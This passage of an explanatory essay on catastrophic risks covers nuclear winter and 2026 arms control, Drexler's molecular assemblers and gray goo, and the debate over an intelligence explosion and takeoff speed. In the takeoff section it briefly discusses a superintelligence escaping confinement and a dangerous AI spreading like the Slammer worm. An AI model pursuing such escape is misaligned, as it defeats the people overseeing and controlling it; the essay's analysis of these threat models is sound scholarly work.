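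The committee concluded that many earlier studies assumed wars too large for today's arsenals, and that countries would more likely use about half of their weapons than all of them. This makes the last row of the table less plausible, because it assumes more warheads than all nine nuclear powers have deployed. Although many real warheads are more powerful than 100 kilotons, a death toll of five billion is therefore closer to a worst case than a forecast. The famine in the smaller wars is harder to dismiss, because India and Pakistan have enough warheads to fight them, although 100 kilotons is a high yield for either country's warheads.

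Even a milder nuclear winter would be abrupt. According to the National Academies' review, rainfall would change within 10 to 14 days of a large injection of soot, and societies would have little chance to adapt, as they can to gradual warming. They would have to prepare in advance. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* describes balanced diets for the 150-million-ton case, made from "resilient foods" that people could still produce with much less sunlight. These diets would depend on industry, energy and trade, and the paper lists damage to all three among its main uncertainties.

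### Arms control without a treaty

New START, the last treaty limiting the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026. The two largest arsenals were without a cap for the first time in more than half a century, the Associated Press reported in *Trump raised a potential nuclear deal between the U.S., Russia and China* (2026). President Trump had turned down President Putin's offer to keep to the old limits while the two sides negotiated. Shortly after the treaty lapsed, the podcast hosts Lewis and Stein discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months in *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026). That deal would have run out in August.

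The American government wants any new agreement to include China. Trump said in May that Xi had responded positively to a three-way cap, and on November 19 Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen. They agreed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has long objected to three-way cuts because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia.

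In one hint of movement, Xi's statement left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first, as the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes. The association campaigns for disarmament, and its editorial *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) is scathing about the summit. It points out that the three countries, with Britain and France, have held formal nuclear talks since 2010 without tangible results on disarmament.

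However, a dialogue on risk might do more than a cap on warheads to reduce the danger of a sudden war. The warheads on high alert already slightly outnumber the 2,000 in the National Academies' largest scenario, so a treaty that cut only the reserves would do little to limit the first few hours of a war. Taking missiles off alert or sharing data on launches would do more, because it would give someone in Petrov's position time to check a warning. The Shenzhen statement doesn't commit anyone to either step.

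### Vinge's bad afternoon

*What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007), a talk to the Long Now Foundation in San Francisco, considers what would happen to civilization if superintelligence never arrived. Vinge still thought that superintelligence was the most likely future short of a catastrophe. In the alternative, which he called the "Age of Failed Dreams", large software projects keep failing, demand for faster computers dries up, and nobody ever builds a strong AI. Software has instead advanced since 2007, but Vinge's war scenario does not depend on software failing, because it requires only weapons and frightened governments.

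Vinge described three futures for this world. In "A Return to MADness", environmental stress drives countries back to mutually assured destruction (MAD), in which each side keeps enough weapons to destroy the other even after being hit first. They use these weapons one "bad afternoon", and the survivors fall back to the Stone Age and gradually die out. In "The Golden Age", population settles at about 3 billion, and education and communication bring a long peace. In "The Wheel of Time", disasters and recoveries alternate for thousands of years, and people who can recover useful software from the ruins become heroes.

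Vinge thought the Wheel of Time was the most probable of his three scenarios. But he called a return to mutually assured destruction (MAD) "a very plausible civilization killer", and it is the only one of the three in which civilization ends for good. He was skeptical of the nuclear winter claims of the 1980s, but he was pessimistic because he thought MAD keeps raising the damage that planners consider acceptable and sets very clever people to work on making sure they can exceed it. This is a slow feedback loop, and countries have so far been able to reverse it. The world now has about a sixth as many warheads as it did at the peak.

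Vinge also thought people had forgotten how narrowly the world escaped nuclear war between 1970 and 1990, when countries might have used tens of thousands of weapons in a few days, perhaps without any deliberate political decision. Petrov's false alarm in 1983 fell in that period. Vinge acknowledged, however, that mutually assured destruction "got us through the 20th century alive." The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, 77 years ago. If the chance of a nuclear war had been 1 percent every year since then, the world would have had a 46 percent chance of getting this far without one. At 0.1 percent a year, the chance would have been 93 percent. Survival to date therefore favors the lower rate by only two to one. Over the next century, the chance of at least one nuclear war would be about 63 percent at the higher rate and 10 percent at the lower.

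### Fast, but finite

Someone has to decide to launch nuclear weapons, and leaders can stop firing at any point if they can still reach each other and their own forces. But nobody can recall a ballistic missile, and the fires would burn and the soot would rise without any further decision. People in countries outside the war, where most of the starvation might occur, could not stop it at any stage.

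Nuclear war uses up the weapons it depends on, unlike the lily pads, which multiply as they spread. Each warhead that explodes leaves one fewer in the world, and it may destroy a factory that could have made another. The war ends when the stocks run out, if not before, so anyone can estimate its upper limit in advance by counting warheads.

Weapons improve during long wars, but a nuclear exchange that lasts a few hours leaves no time for this. The atomic bomb was developed during World War II, and American crews in that war needed several raids to learn which pattern of napalm best set a city on fire. Such learning takes months or years, and it depends on laboratories and factories that the enemy can bomb. One attack can also make later ones less effective. Early raids on Nagoya burned gaps that acted as firebreaks, and later crews found it nearly impossible to start a large firestorm there.

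It is much less clear whether the effects are reversible. The worst case in the Japanese data is Hiroshima, which lost about a fifth of its people, and the rest of the country could help. The largest war in Xia's table would kill well over half of humanity, and the Japanese data offer no evidence of what would happen then. The Black Death is a closer comparison, and it shows that huge losses do not by themselves end a civilization. It killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people, and the population took around two centuries to recover, but it is barely visible on Vinge's chart of the past 50,000 years.

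Medieval villages grew their own food and made most of their own tools, but a modern farm needs fuel, fertilizer and spare parts from far away. The National Academies' review warns that damage in one place could spread through supply chains, finance and communications. Recovery could fail if harvests stayed poor for longer than stored food lasted, if no undamaged region could make what the others had lost, or if another war came before the world had recovered from the first. *Extinction of the human species* considers it unlikely that a nuclear war would kill everyone directly. In Xia's model, Australia could still feed its people even after the largest war, but nobody knows whether a country of 28 million could keep making medicines, machine tools and computer chips by itself, or how long it would take to restart production if it could not.

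## Self-replicating nanotechnology

A machine that built copies of itself would become more common the longer it ran, whereas a nuclear war uses up its weapons. Living cells already copy themselves, but no engineer has built a machine of any size that can do so from raw materials. In 1986 K. Eric Drexler forecast in *Engines of Creation* that people would build such machines on the scale of molecules, and that the results would "sweep the world within ten to fifty years," or by 2036 at the latest.

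### The assembler

Chemists usually mix substances and let the molecules collide at random, so they have little control over which part of a large molecule reacts. Drexler's assembler would hold an unfinished object in place and push small reactive molecules, one at a time, against chosen spots until they bonded. It would follow instructions on a molecular tape. Drexler expected assemblers to build almost any stable structure, including more assemblers.

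Drexler's main evidence that assemblers are feasible was the ribosome, the part of a living cell that reads a genetic message and joins amino acids in the order it specifies to make a protein. Ribosomes prove that a molecular machine can follow a program, but they make only proteins, and protein machines fail when heated or dried. Drexler therefore imagined that engineers would learn to design new proteins, use those to build tougher machines, and use the tougher machines to build in metal, ceramic or diamond. He concluded that assemblers "definitely are feasible." The ribosome doesn't establish that, because it is soft and works in water, while Drexler's later machines would be hard and dry.

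### Thirty-six doublings

To estimate how fast a replicator could copy itself, Drexler divided the number of atoms in it by the number it could place each second. He estimated that a single assembler arm would contain about a million atoms. The whole machine, with several arms, a tape reader and a simple computer, would contain less than 150 million, but he assumed a billion to be safe. Some enzymes process almost a million molecules a second, so he assumed the arm could place a million atoms a second. At that rate, the replicator would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, which is close to the time a bacterium takes to divide in good conditions.

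A replicator that could make 36 copies of itself in ten hours would lead to about 68.7 billion replicators (2³⁶) in that time if every copy also made copies at the same rate, because the total would double 36 times. Drexler calculated that the replicators would weigh a ton in less than a day and outweigh the Earth in less than two, though the chemicals supplying them would run out long before then.

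Most of the growth is invisible, as it was on the lily pond. If their atoms are mostly carbon, the 68.7 billion replicators together weigh little more than a milligram. About eight hours later, the growing population weighs a ton.

Drexler didn't expect replicators to outweigh the Earth, and his examples of useful manufacturing are much slower. A flat sheet of assemblers, each placing a million atoms a second, would take more than a year to build a slab one meter thick. Assemblers with faster arms might do it in a day, but their waste heat might ruin the machinery. He suggested making small blocks in many places at once and stacking them like bricks.

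### Design-ahead

Fast copying alone would not transform the world in a week, because people would still have to work out what to build. Drexler argued that engineers, who already know the laws that govern ordinary matter, could design products on computers before anyone had the tools to make them. He called this "design-ahead" and expected competition to push companies and governments to do it as assemblers came closer. Once assemblers worked, they could supply the factories and the materials, and "years of quiet design progress may well erupt into hardware with unprecedented suddenness."

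Drexler worried most about what a government might do with such a stock of designs. Replicators could become abundant within days, and their owner could program them to build copies of existing weapons from stronger materials. He thought the first country to succeed might rapidly gain a lead large enough to overpower all its rivals.

The plan depends on designs that work the first time. Drexler proposed wide safety margins and alternative versions in case one failed. That seems reasonable for a strut or a gear, but a new drug or aircraft has to work in surroundings that nobody can simulate completely. The Castle Bravo test surprised its designers even though they had good theory. Design-ahead could save years of work, but some testing would still have to wait until the hardware existed.

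### Smalley's objections

Richard Smalley, the best-known critic of assemblers, came to nanotechnology through Drexler's book. He shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, which are hollow molecules of carbon. In his 2001 Scientific American article, *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, Smalley asked how soon we will see Drexler's tiny robots and replied, "The simple answer is never." He argued that a robot's fingers, being made of atoms themselves, would be too fat to control every atom taking part in a reaction and too sticky to let go of the atoms they held.

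Drexler replied in an open letter in 2003, and he and Smalley exchanged letters in a trade magazine for chemists, which Rudy Baum (2003) introduced in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Drexler denied that his machines had such fingers and said they would position whole reactive molecules, as enzymes do. The atoms in each molecule would stay attached to their neighbors without help.

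Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but said that enzymes work only in water, and that nothing working in water could make steel or a silicon crystal. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning arms would move the molecules instead of a liquid, and they would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping molecules apart until they were needed. In the last letter, Smalley said that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one. He had seen no convincing argument that more than a few reactions would work reliably.

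Drexler had the stronger argument against Smalley's claim that controlled synthesis requires water. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that he cofounded, pointed to almost two decades of published research on enzymes working without water. In a 2004 letter reprinted in the institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler wrote that no scientist had been willing to endorse Smalley's claim.

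Smalley's point about the short list is harder to dismiss. Drexler noted that skilled chemists already make a vast range of substances, but a chemist can throw away the failures. If a replicator with a billion atoms made one mistake in every million placements, each copy would have a thousand atoms out of place. According to *Engines of Creation*, some cells copy DNA with less than one error in 100 billion operations, because they proofread the result. An assembler might need similar proofreading for every kind of bond it makes, and only experiments can show how many kinds it could manage.

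### Jones's six problems

Richard Jones, a British physicist, made more detailed objections in *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, a post on his blog Soft Machines. Jones agrees that biology proves nanomachines are possible. He also considers Drexler's hard version feasible in theory, according to the Foresight Institute, but he doubts that it would work well or that anyone can say how to build it.

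A gear might not keep the shape its designer gave it, because atoms at a surface tend to rearrange themselves and some tiny diamonds grow a coating like graphite. One supporter replied in the comments that such coatings could be useful. The parts would also shake constantly at room temperature. Drexler had calculated that an arm could hold its tip steady to within the width of an atom, but Jones pointed out that everything the arm was attached to would shake too. Where simulations allow a comparison, they show more friction, and therefore more heat, than Drexler estimated. Drexler's design for a motor was only an outline.

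Jones also asked how a machine that needs a near-perfect vacuum inside could take in raw materials without letting in stray water or oxygen. Living cells use pumps to select molecules, but those pumps are flexible and make mistakes. A reader suggested purifying the materials first with larger equipment, which might solve part of the problem.

His last objection was that he could see no way to get from soft machines in water to hard machines in a vacuum. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015) records Drexler's answer, which was to introduce mechanical transport while the machines were still in liquid and then reduce the liquid gradually as the machinery improved. But Drexler had not written much about this step.

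None of these objections proves that assemblers are impossible, and Jones did not claim that they did. He said that, as a referee, he would reject a $50 million proposal to develop the technology but suggest $2 million for studies of the six problems, which still seems about right.

### Gray goo

Drexler's book became notorious for an idea that takes up only about a page. He wrote that tough replicators that could eat almost anything might spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days." People in the field called this the "gray goo problem." Jones thinks such visions are "probably wide of the mark," as a caption to Jones's article *The future of nanotechnology* puts it.

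Robert Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, calculated how fast gray goo could spread. He assumed a replicator that was much simpler than Drexler's and could copy itself in 100 seconds. The table shows how long converting all living matter would take if each limit applied alone.

| Limit | Time |
|---|---|
| Copying speed | 2 hours |
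| Spreading on the wind from one place | about a month |
| Spreading on the wind from 10,000 places | 6 hours |
| Waste heat, with 4°C of warming | about 20 months |
| Waste heat, with the Earth at the boiling point of water | about 2 weeks |

Shortages of particular elements could slow copying further. Sulfur is so scarce in living things that some designs might need up to 41 times as long to copy themselves.

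To calculate the heat limit, Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of replicators would release 100 million joules, roughly as much as burning two kilograms of gasoline. The living world weighs about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, so converting all of it would release 5 × 10²³ joules. The Earth can get rid of that heat only by radiating it into space. In his model, a planet that is 4°C warmer radiates about 10¹⁶ watts more. At that rate, radiating away the heat would take 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 20 months.

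At that temperature, the replicators could add only about 100 million kilograms a second in total, no matter how many there were. Growth would therefore change from exponential to linear. With a copying time of 100 seconds, this would happen when the replicators weighed about 10 billion kilograms, or two millionths of the mass of all living matter.

This limit is real, but nothing would force the replicators to stay below 4°C of warming. Freitas chose that figure because monitors would notice the warming almost at once, and he concluded that faster replication would produce more heat and be easier to detect. The time needed also depends on how efficient the machines are. If they released a thousandth as much heat, it would fall from 20 months to about 14 hours, although Freitas knew of no design that could do this.

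Peter McCluskey (2000), in *New paper on Grey Goo problem*, found a more serious gap, which is that goo could kill living things without converting them. A replicator might turn a tenth of what it consumed into copies and leave the rest in small pieces for later, which would let the destruction spread about ten times as fast while producing the same heat. McCluskey also doubted that early detection would be enough, since people often detect wildfires and invasions early and still fail to stop them.

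### Factories that stay where they are

Drexler later tried to separate molecular manufacturing from gray goo. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix published "Safe Exponential Manufacturing," which Drexler (2004) summarized in *You have been 'grey gooed'*. They argued that molecular manufacturing would be simpler and more efficient with systems that do not replicate themselves. A manufacturer would want something like a desktop factory, with fixed machinery and materials supplied by pipe, and would not need to make it able to move about, find food or digest leaves.

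This makes an accident much less likely. Freitas had already concluded that goo was very unlikely to arise purely by accident, because a machine that could eat every kind of living matter would take long and deliberate work. But the argument does not rule out someone making goo on purpose, and Phoenix thinks that someone eventually will try.

Sudden change would still be possible, because one factory could make the parts of another. In *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler described production systems that could double their equipment in less than 10,000 seconds, or about 2.8 hours. At that rate, one factory could become a million in a little over two days. Each doubling would need more feedstock, more electricity and an owner who wanted more factories, so people would have many chances to stop the process. It is less clear that they would want to, since a government in an arms race would have strong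 reasons to continue.

### Hanson on suddenness

Robin Hanson, the economist who debated Yudkowsky, asked how quickly the machines would arrive, rather than what would happen once they existed. *My Critique Of Drexler*, his 2013 post on Overcoming Bias, responds to Drexler's later book *Radical Abundance*. Hanson admires Drexler's engineering and agrees that physics allows machines of this kind. He objects that Drexler gives no reason to expect them suddenly, except that people who had them could do many things quickly. He points out that jet planes can circle the world in a day or two, but this never meant that the first country with any industry could conquer the world.

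Hanson guessed that the world had come 10 to 30 percent of the way to full nanotechnology in the 27 years since *Engines of Creation*, with no noticeable acceleration, and that one to three centuries remained. At a constant pace, his percentages imply 63 to 243 more years. Hanson seems to know that the guess is rough, and one of his readers objected that he assumes human minds will do the work.

Design-ahead partly answers Hanson. It would produce a burst of new products if one breakthrough suddenly made thousands of finished designs buildable. If the tools improve gradually, people will build each design as soon as they can, so no large stock of designs will accumulate. In a 2015 conversation with Open Philanthropy, Drexler described a "continuous gradient" from soft to hard machines, which fits Hanson's picture better than that of *Engines of Creation*. A sudden change would require some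 late step on the gradient to matter far more than the others. The obvious candidate is the step at which a factory can first make all its own parts, because growth before then depends on outside suppliers.

### What exists in 2026

No laboratory has an assembler or a nanofactory, or is close to building one. The U.S. National Academy of Sciences found no specific errors in Drexler's calculations but said that nobody could reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates or speed of such systems. Britain's Royal Society saw no evidence in the scientific literature that such systems were possible.

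Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization, described both verdicts in its review of "atomically precise manufacturing," the name Drexler now prefers. It interviewed five people, including Drexler, Phoenix and Jones, and called the review shallow. The interviewees generally thought some form of the technology was possible in principle, but disagreed about which form and when. Drexler and Phoenix thought a dangerous version might be developed in as little as a decade with heavy investment and an agreed plan, while the others expected it later. Open Philanthropy considered cheap mass production of weapons a more pressing danger than gray goo.

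The work on soft machines has made the most progress. In 1986 Drexler reported that the best computer programs could not predict how a long protein chain would fold. AI programs now do this routinely, and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to researchers who predict protein structures and design new proteins. Laboratories also fold DNA into boxes, hinges and small rotary motors, a technique called DNA origami. Some DNA structures can double in number, but people have to supply ready-made pieces and drive each round with heat and ultraviolet light. The program in Foresight Institute's *Molecular Machines* (2021) includes sessions on light-driven switches and on probing molecular machines with microscopes. These devices are parts for a machine, and a factory would need many thousands of them working together.

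Work on the hard route began earlier and has moved more slowly. In 1989 researchers at IBM used a scanning microscope to spell the company's name with 35 xenon atoms. Physicists have since made transistors by placing single phosphorus atoms in silicon. This work depends on a large instrument to move the atoms, and none of the structures made this way can move atoms themselves.

Chemists are still a long way from building Drexler's assembler. In 2013 a team at the University of Manchester built a molecular machine that joined three amino acids in a set order, as a ribosome does. The machine took about 12 hours to add each amino acid. The assembler would perform a million steps a second, about 43 billion times as fast, and would have to work with many more kinds of molecule.

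Biology could produce a dangerous new replicator sooner. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* about mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary life. Nobody has made one, and the scientists thought it would take at least a decade. But such bacteria might escape many of the defenses that protect people, animals and plants from infection, and spread widely. The group included researchers who had hoped to create mirror life, and it recommended that nobody do so without strong evidence that it would be safe. Mirror bacteria are the most credible version of Drexler's fear that artificial "bacteria" might outcompete real ones, and they wouldn't require assemblers, because cells already divide.

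### Stopping a replicator

A nanofactory would depend on human decisions, because its owner could cut off the power or the feedstock. Drexler has suggested building factories that can make only a limited range of products, excluding weapons. That would work as long as every maker of factories agreed to it, but one unrestricted factory could make others like it.

A free-living replicator could keep copying itself without further human decisions. With a copying time of 1,000 seconds, its population could double 86 times in a day, so any defense would have to be in place before it began to spread. Drexler thought a dangerous replicator would be much easier to design than a defense against it, just as a bacterium is much simpler than an immune system. Since the defenses would probably also require assemblers, he expected a period of danger between the first replicators and the first good protection.

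To get through that period, Drexler proposed keeping replicators in sealed laboratories and designing them so that they could not survive outside. They could carry a counter that stopped them after a fixed number of copies, or need an artificial "vitamin" that does not exist in nature. Spare copies of their instructions would let them correct mutations, which would keep them from evolving. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, workshops in the 1990s developed such ideas into the Foresight Guidelines on Molecular Nanotechnology. Withholding the vitamin would stop replication, much as Fermi's cadmium rods could stop the chain reaction in his reactor. This would protect well against accidents, but a hostile designer could build replicators that did not need the vitamin.

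There would probably be years of warning before anyone reached this stage. The people Open Philanthropy interviewed thought a close observer of the field was extremely unlikely to be surprised, unless a government developed the technology in secret. That exception is large, because work on nuclear chain reactions became secret just as it became important. For now, researchers publish openly, and their machines stop when the chemicals run out.

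## The argument for an intelligence explosion and its first critics

Unlike Drexler's replicators, which would make copies no better than themselves, a machine that could design its own successor might start a series in which each machine is better than the last. In the 1960s the British statistician I. J. Good argued that this would leave human intelligence far behind. People have disagreed ever since about how quickly it would happen, and much of the dispute is about one step in Good's reasoning.

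### Good's argument

Good had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes during the Second World War. In an early version of the idea, Good (1962) suggested that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could build one with that of a human baby at many times the expense, and one with that of a baby Newton for a little more. They could then educate the machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He expected science to advance explosively from that point.

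The better-known version is Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first such machine would therefore be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Good thought human survival depended on building one early, and that somebody probably would before the twentieth century ended.

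The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rewrote the argument as three premises:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. If there is, there will soon be AI more intelligent than any person.
3. If there is, there will soon be superintelligence, as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse.

Chalmers uses "soon" to mean within decades. He also allows for "defeaters" that could prevent an intelligence explosion, such as a disaster (which would include a nuclear war), a loss of interest, or a deliberate effort to stop it.

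Chalmers supports the first premise by pointing out that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some foresight, should be able to do it faster. The second premise depends on how the first human-level AI is created. Parents already create human-level intelligence by having children, but they can't produce geniuses by getting better at having children. Programmers, however, can improve almost any program they have written.

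### The step that needs defending

Good's own contribution is the third premise, which is incomplete. If a machine is a better designer than any person, it can produce better designs than people can, possibly including one for a machine better than itself. But this doesn't establish how much better that machine would be, and an explosion needs a long run of improvements that do not shrink too fast.

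If each machine designs a successor 10 percent more intelligent than itself, the 49th successor is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first machine. Now suppose that the improvements halve each time, from 10 percent to 5 percent to 2.5 percent and so on. Every machine still designs a better one, as Good said, but none is more than about 21 percent more intelligent than the first.

The missing assumption, which Chalmers calls the "proportionality thesis", is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He regards it as the argument's most crucial assumption and the most promising one to attack. Returns might diminish, as in the second series, or intelligence might have a ceiling. More intelligent systems also might not be much better at design, just as many clever people are not much better at it than others.

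It is also hard to say what "10 percent more intelligent" means. Chalmers concedes that if the argument works on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. He suggests replacing intelligence with a narrower, self-amplifying ability. Programming is a plausible candidate, because a better programmer can write a better programming system. Other abilities would then improve to the extent that they correlate with programming ability, which seems likelier for science than for wisdom. This improves on Good's argument, because people can test how well a machine programs. The thesis also only has to hold until machines are far more capable than we are.

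Even a long run of proportionate improvements would be slow if each took decades. Chalmers uses a separate argument for speed, from the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, which Yudkowsky condensed in a 1996 essay. Its premise is that computing speed doubles with every two years of work. Once AIs do the work, they double their own speed in two years, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. These periods add up to four years, by which time the AIs' speed would be infinite. Physical limits would stop the process earlier, and so might any step that faster thinking cannot speed up, such as building a chip factory or running an experiment. Yudkowsky later marked the essay, which had predicted a singularity by 2021, as obsolete.

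### Vinge's runaway

Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993) brought Good's idea to a much wider audience. Vinge wrote that greater-than-human intelligence might appear in computers, in large networks together with their users, in people closely linked to computers, or in biologically enhanced brains. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge expected the change to be very fast because a similar speedup had happened before. Animals adapt only about as fast as natural selection works. People can imagine what would happen if they tried something, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge expected machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds to be as far removed from us as we are from other animals. He called the change "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control."

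Vinge gave two further reasons why an intelligence explosion would be beyond control, since exponential growth alone would not make it so. He argued first that nobody could prevent it, because every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a country that banned such advances would only ensure that others made them first. He also argued that nobody could confine the resulting superintelligence. He asked readers to imagine being locked up by guards who think a million times more slowly than they do. A week for the guards would be about 19,000 years for the prisoner, who would probably find a way out.

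The argument about competition is too strong, because even a ban that only delayed the technology by ten years would give people more time to prepare. Vinge himself left some room for choice. He wrote that people would set the starting conditions, though, as with an avalanche, it may be hard to know which nudge is right.

Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, whereas he thought von Neumann had used the term for ordinary technological progress. Without superhuman intelligence, he wrote, people would only get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed." By this standard the atomic bomb was not a singularity, and assemblers would not be one either if people were still in charge of design. Vinge was also not much impressed by speed alone. He doubted that a dog's mind, run fast enough to live a thousand years, would arrive at a human insight.

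In a later essay, Vinge distinguished a soft takeoff, which is gradual, from a hard one, which he thought more likely. Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* quotes his description of a hard takeoff, in which a research group tries variations on its theory until one experiment works and the result transforms the world within hours. He cited the speed of malicious software such as the Slammer worm and the rise of humans among the animals as reasons to think this possible.

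The Slammer worm is weak evidence that a program can improve itself in minutes. In January 2003 it infected most of the vulnerable computers on the internet in about ten minutes, and at first the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds. But it spread by copying one tiny, unchanging program onto machines with a flaw that Microsoft had already issued a fix for. It does show that a program can spread in minutes, which would matter if a dangerous AI ever tried to escape.

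The rise of humans is better evidence of improvement, but it does not show that improvement could happen within hours. Early humans changed the world quickly compared with natural selection, but they still took many thousands of years. Machines a thousand times as fast as people would get through a century of human progress in about five weeks. To do it in ten hours, they would have to be nearly 90,000 times as fast.

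### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* reduced the question of speed to a single line:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort put into improving the system, whether by people or by the system itself. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort each further improvement takes.

Suppose a team supplies 100 units of effort a year and each 1 percent improvement takes 10 units, so the system improves by 10 percent a year. If the system then starts doing as much of the work as the team, effort doubles to 200 units and the rate doubles to 20 percent. But if the easy ideas have run out by then and each 1 percent takes 40 units, the rate falls to 5 percent even with the system's help. In Chalmers's case of shrinking improvements, recalcitrance rises faster than the machines' contribution.

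Bostrom expected optimization power, the effort put into improving a system, to rise steeply near human level. A promising system would attract money and talent, and past the crossover point it would supply most of the effort itself. He also thought recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the system, might be low. A machine that had just learned to read well could go through a whole library, and its owners could buy it more computers. He concluded that a takeoff, if it came, would probably be explosive.

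The formula is useful for keeping the two questions apart, but it is not enough to make a prediction. Recalcitrance is defined as effort divided by improvement, so the formula fits any history, fast or slow. Forecasting with it requires measuring how recalcitrance changes as a field advances, and later mathematical models are attempts to do this.

### Chimpanzees, hardware and source code

Yudkowsky gives three main reasons to expect that recalcitrance will be low or that optimization power will leap. Christiano, who thinks a gradual takeoff more likely, has been his most persistent critic in recent years. Yudkowsky went through Christiano's arguments one by one in a long commentary, part of Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021).

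The first reason is human evolution. According to Yudkowsky, chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the technology in a human brain, but far less than 10 percent of the human impact on the world. Natural selection shaped human brains for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans, but the same brains also let people build nuclear power plants. Since selection adds only a few genes at a time, a fairly small change to an ape's brain must be able to produce a huge range of abilities at once.

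The blogger Scott Alexander (2022), in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, applies the same pace to AI. Humans and chimpanzees have been separate for about 7 million of the 500 million years since complex animals appeared. On the same scale, AI research, which began in the mid-1950s, would go from chimpanzee-level to human-level intelligence in about a year. He rightly calls this comparison very forced.

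Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for skill at science or technology, so easy improvements in those abilities could go unmade for millions of years, until evolution happened to produce them. AI companies want their systems to be useful and would make such an improvement as soon as they found it. Alexander compares the chimpanzees to a company that makes brilliant products but forgot to set up a sales department. Its sales leap when it opens one, but few companies that care about profit would forget to have one.

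Yudkowsky answered that the leap is still evidence about minds, whoever is looking for the improvement. He argued that some small change brings a lot of general ability, and that AI researchers could come across it too. I think both sides are partly right, but they are answering different questions. Human evolution is good evidence that such a change exists, but poor evidence about how suddenly a deliberate search would find it.

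The second reason is that a program can run on a hundred times as many chips, whereas a human brain cannot grow a hundredfold. If those chips already exist when someone first gets the program right, its abilities could leap as soon as its owners use them. This situation is called a hardware overhang. Yudkowsky also stresses speed, and Alexander quotes his example of minds that run a million times as fast as ours. They would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and in about 21 hours would experience as much time as passed between the birth of Socrates and the death of Turing.

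Christiano replies that, in general, sudden leaps happen in neglected fields, and that heavy investment produces the intermediate advances first. A company that already spends all it can on chips has no unused reserve that could suddenly give it a hundred times more computing power. But an overhang can also come from a more efficient method. If a new method needs only a hundredth of the computing power of the old one, the company can move all its chips over to it and get the same leap.

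The third reason is self-modification. An AI could read its own source code, copy itself and try out changes on the copies, which people cannot do. Christiano replied that an AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is great at it. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky objected that "before" might mean a month or an hour, and that a nuclear chain reaction, as in Fermi's pile, behaves very differently at a multiplication factor of 1.001 than at 0.999.

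Alexander sides with Christiano here. He pictures AI research as a mixture of human and machine labor in which the human share gradually shrinks. By the time a breakthrough takes a thousandth of an hour of human work, removing that work makes little difference. He thinks Yudkowsky's view requires progress to be full of gaps, with AI helping a little, then getting no more helpful, and then suddenly becoming superintelligent.

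But a steadily shrinking human share can still produce a steep rise in speed. If people have to do a tenth of the work at their usual pace, research can go at most ten times as fast as before, and if they have to do a hundredth, at most a hundred times as fast. Most of the acceleration therefore comes near the end, even though the human share never drops suddenly.

### Thousands of small insights

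Hanson had raised a different objection in 2008, in a debate with Yudkowsky that ran over dozens of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Hanson asked readers to imagine an investor who hears from a company called UberTool, which has a set of tools that are good for improving one another. The company plans to improve them repeatedly in secret until it can suddenly dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor of this, and why anyone who doubted it of UberTool should believe it of a small AI project.

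Hanson's real-life example was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team amazed a thousand computer professionals with the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had seen the future about as clearly as anyone could, yet his team never became radically productive, and he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson doubted that even a trip forward in time to see modern software would have helped much. He argued that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually build up in a large community of makers and users.

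Hanson expected growth to speed up. By his rough estimates, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by foraging, every thousand years under farming, and every 15 years or so under industry. Growth therefore became about 250 times faster with farming, and nearly 70 times faster again with industry. Another change of that size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months, which would be a fast takeoff in the terms used here.

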